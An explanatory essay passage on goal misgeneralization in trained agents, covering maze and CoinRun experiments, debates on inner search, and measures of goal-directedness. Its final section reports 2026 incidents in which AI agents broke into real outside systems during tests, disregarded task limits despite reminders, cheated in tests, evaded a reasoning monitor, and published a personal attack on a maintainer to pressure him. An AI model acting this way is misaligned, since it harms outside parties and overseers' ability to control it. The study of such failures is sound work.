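The remedy didn't depend on whether the network used search. When the experimenters put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the altered levels without any information about reward and learned to go for the coin. Both remedies require developers to know, or at least suspect, which features training has failed to separate.

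### Several goals in one maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of one of these networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

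Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, with 38 per cent fewer errors. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues. The three distances are far from a full explanation, since the model was still wrong 17.6 per cent of the time.

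One of those distances is the straight line from the decision point to the cheese. It helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the route. A planner that compared routes only by length would ignore the straight-line distance, so the network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. When the researchers raised a single activation out of 32,768, the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

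This redirection resembles claim 5, the retargeting of a general search, but it was only partial and worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner. In small mazes, the network gave each step towards the chosen square a typical probability of 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. The experiments show that researchers can find and partly control what a network is heading for without knowing whether it searches, but they don't test whether the network compares routes.

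### Is there a separate goal to find?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the idea that an AI system has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery for achieving goals. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, talk of goals is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. Training produces many heuristics that respond to different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise the result as a goal.

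Part of their argument is that a replaceable goal would make a network less efficient. The network would have to keep information that is useless for its current task in case it became useful for another goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for the current task. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective wouldn't necessarily determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This system searches and has an objective. But as $N$ grows, they expect it to choose plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail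 the hospital into cancelling surgery, because a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans wouldn't rate such a plan as especially safe.

The maze network supports much of this view, since its goals depend on context and many of its channels represent the cheese's position. However, editing one activation was enough to change its destination, so the destination is at least partly separable from the network's ability to get there.

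Belrose and Pope conclude that there is little reason to expect AI systems to scheme, meaning to hide ulterior motives from their developers. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't rule out failures like the one in CoinRun. "Go right" and "get the coin" describe the agent's behaviour in training equally well, so a reductionist can't tell from that behaviour alone which will still fit when the coin moves. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

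### Would search make the failure worse?

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues from compute efficiency that training doesn't favour inner search, but allows that it might still favour goal-directed behaviour. Vendrov's intuition is that, among equally capable systems, those that search are more brittle and more likely to generalize catastrophically. Vendrov adds that very capable systems of either kind could be lethal.

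A simple calculation shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a flaw in a system's evaluation makes one plan in 1,000 look excellent when it is actually terrible. A system that considers 10 plans will come across such a plan about 1 per cent of the time. A system that considers 5,000 will do so with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993,$$

and will then probably choose it. A controller that applies familiar responses has fewer chances to find the flaw. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both systems draw their plans from the same source.

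No experiment described here has compared a searching network with an equally capable non-searching one after the same change in circumstances. If Vendrov is right, evidence that a network relies on heuristics is somewhat reassuring about how badly it might fail. That evidence still doesn't show that the heuristics serve the right goal.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Researchers can try to measure goal-directedness from behaviour when they don't know the internal mechanism. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's path, that it is an agent trying to reach some location or that it is a "device" following a fixed policy without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was an agent when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. Both policies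 failed the task, but only the first failed in a goal-directed way. The calculation uses only the path, so a searching network and a bag of heuristics that took the same path would get the same score.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_0]}{E[R_c] - E[R_0]},$$

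where $E[R_\pi]$ is the model's average score, $E[R_0]$ is the score from random choices, and $E[R_c]$ is the best score the model could get by making full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and can take as many imprecise measurements of their heights as it likes. If random choices gave 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model's tower came to 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75.

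The researchers estimated $E[R_c]$ by testing each ability separately. They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only somewhat. The experimenter must specify the goal, so this measure shows how hard a model works at its assigned task but cannot reveal a goal that nobody suspected.

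*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through grids to a goal square, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

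The second figure needs context, because a random step in an open grid would often go towards the key too, and the model made few suboptimal moves. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It seems biased towards keys even though nobody trained it on this game.

The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several steps long from the model's activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a model's goal, partly because a model may fail through lack of ability and a model with the wrong goal could behave well during a test. Like other probes, though, theirs don't show that the model uses the decoded information.

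Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can give an objective answer. Their example is a mouse that runs towards cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and its path fits all three. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a formal measure can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher still has to decide how finely to distinguish one goal from another.

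Some of these distinctions can be tested, as the permeable wall in CoinRun showed, though no experiment will settle every one. A developer also doesn't need a complete description of an agent's goal to predict that it will run past the coin.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

The grid worlds and games are artificial, but in 2026 AI agents also took harmful actions against real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had instructions to find a piece of secret information in a simulated environment without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

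In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later found biased reasoning and recklessness, most seriously in Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of this model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

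Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. At one point in the incident, these signs led the model to acknowledge that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it was about as likely as before to act outside the test. It did stop pursuing the original plan when told explicitly that it was on the real internet.

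Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but their effect faded. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found related behaviour in one of its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to avoid using it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

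Anthropic (2026) describes an incident outside testing in which a maintainer rejected an agent's proposed change to a software library. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed.

These incidents show that serious harm doesn't require a hidden goal. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned task, or that they tried to avoid oversight. The models did the task but disregarded limits their developers would have wanted them to respect. The incidents don't show that a network without search can pursue the wrong goal, because the Claude models could search in their written reasoning.

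This persistence could come from an internal objective such as "finish the exercise", or from a strong habit of continuing whatever the model had been doing. The reminders stopped working within three turns, which fits the habit a little better, because a model whose objective included the limits shouldn't lose them that quickly. The effect on the owners of the affected systems is the same either way.

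Differences between models seem to depend more on training than on ability. In a separate analysis of security tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

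Anthropic found that classifiers that block dangerous requests would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

### Planning for the intended goal

A network can also plan internally without pursuing a harmful goal. Langosco and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer causes goal misgeneralization only if its inner objective differs from the one its developers intended. The Sokoban network used its plans for the puzzles it was trained to solve, and Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme because someone had asked for a poem.

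A planner with the right objective can still choose bad means. Langosco and colleagues mention a system that is meant to make accurate predictions and does so by making self-fulfilling ones. For example, it might predict a run on a bank and be right because customers read the prediction and withdrew their money.
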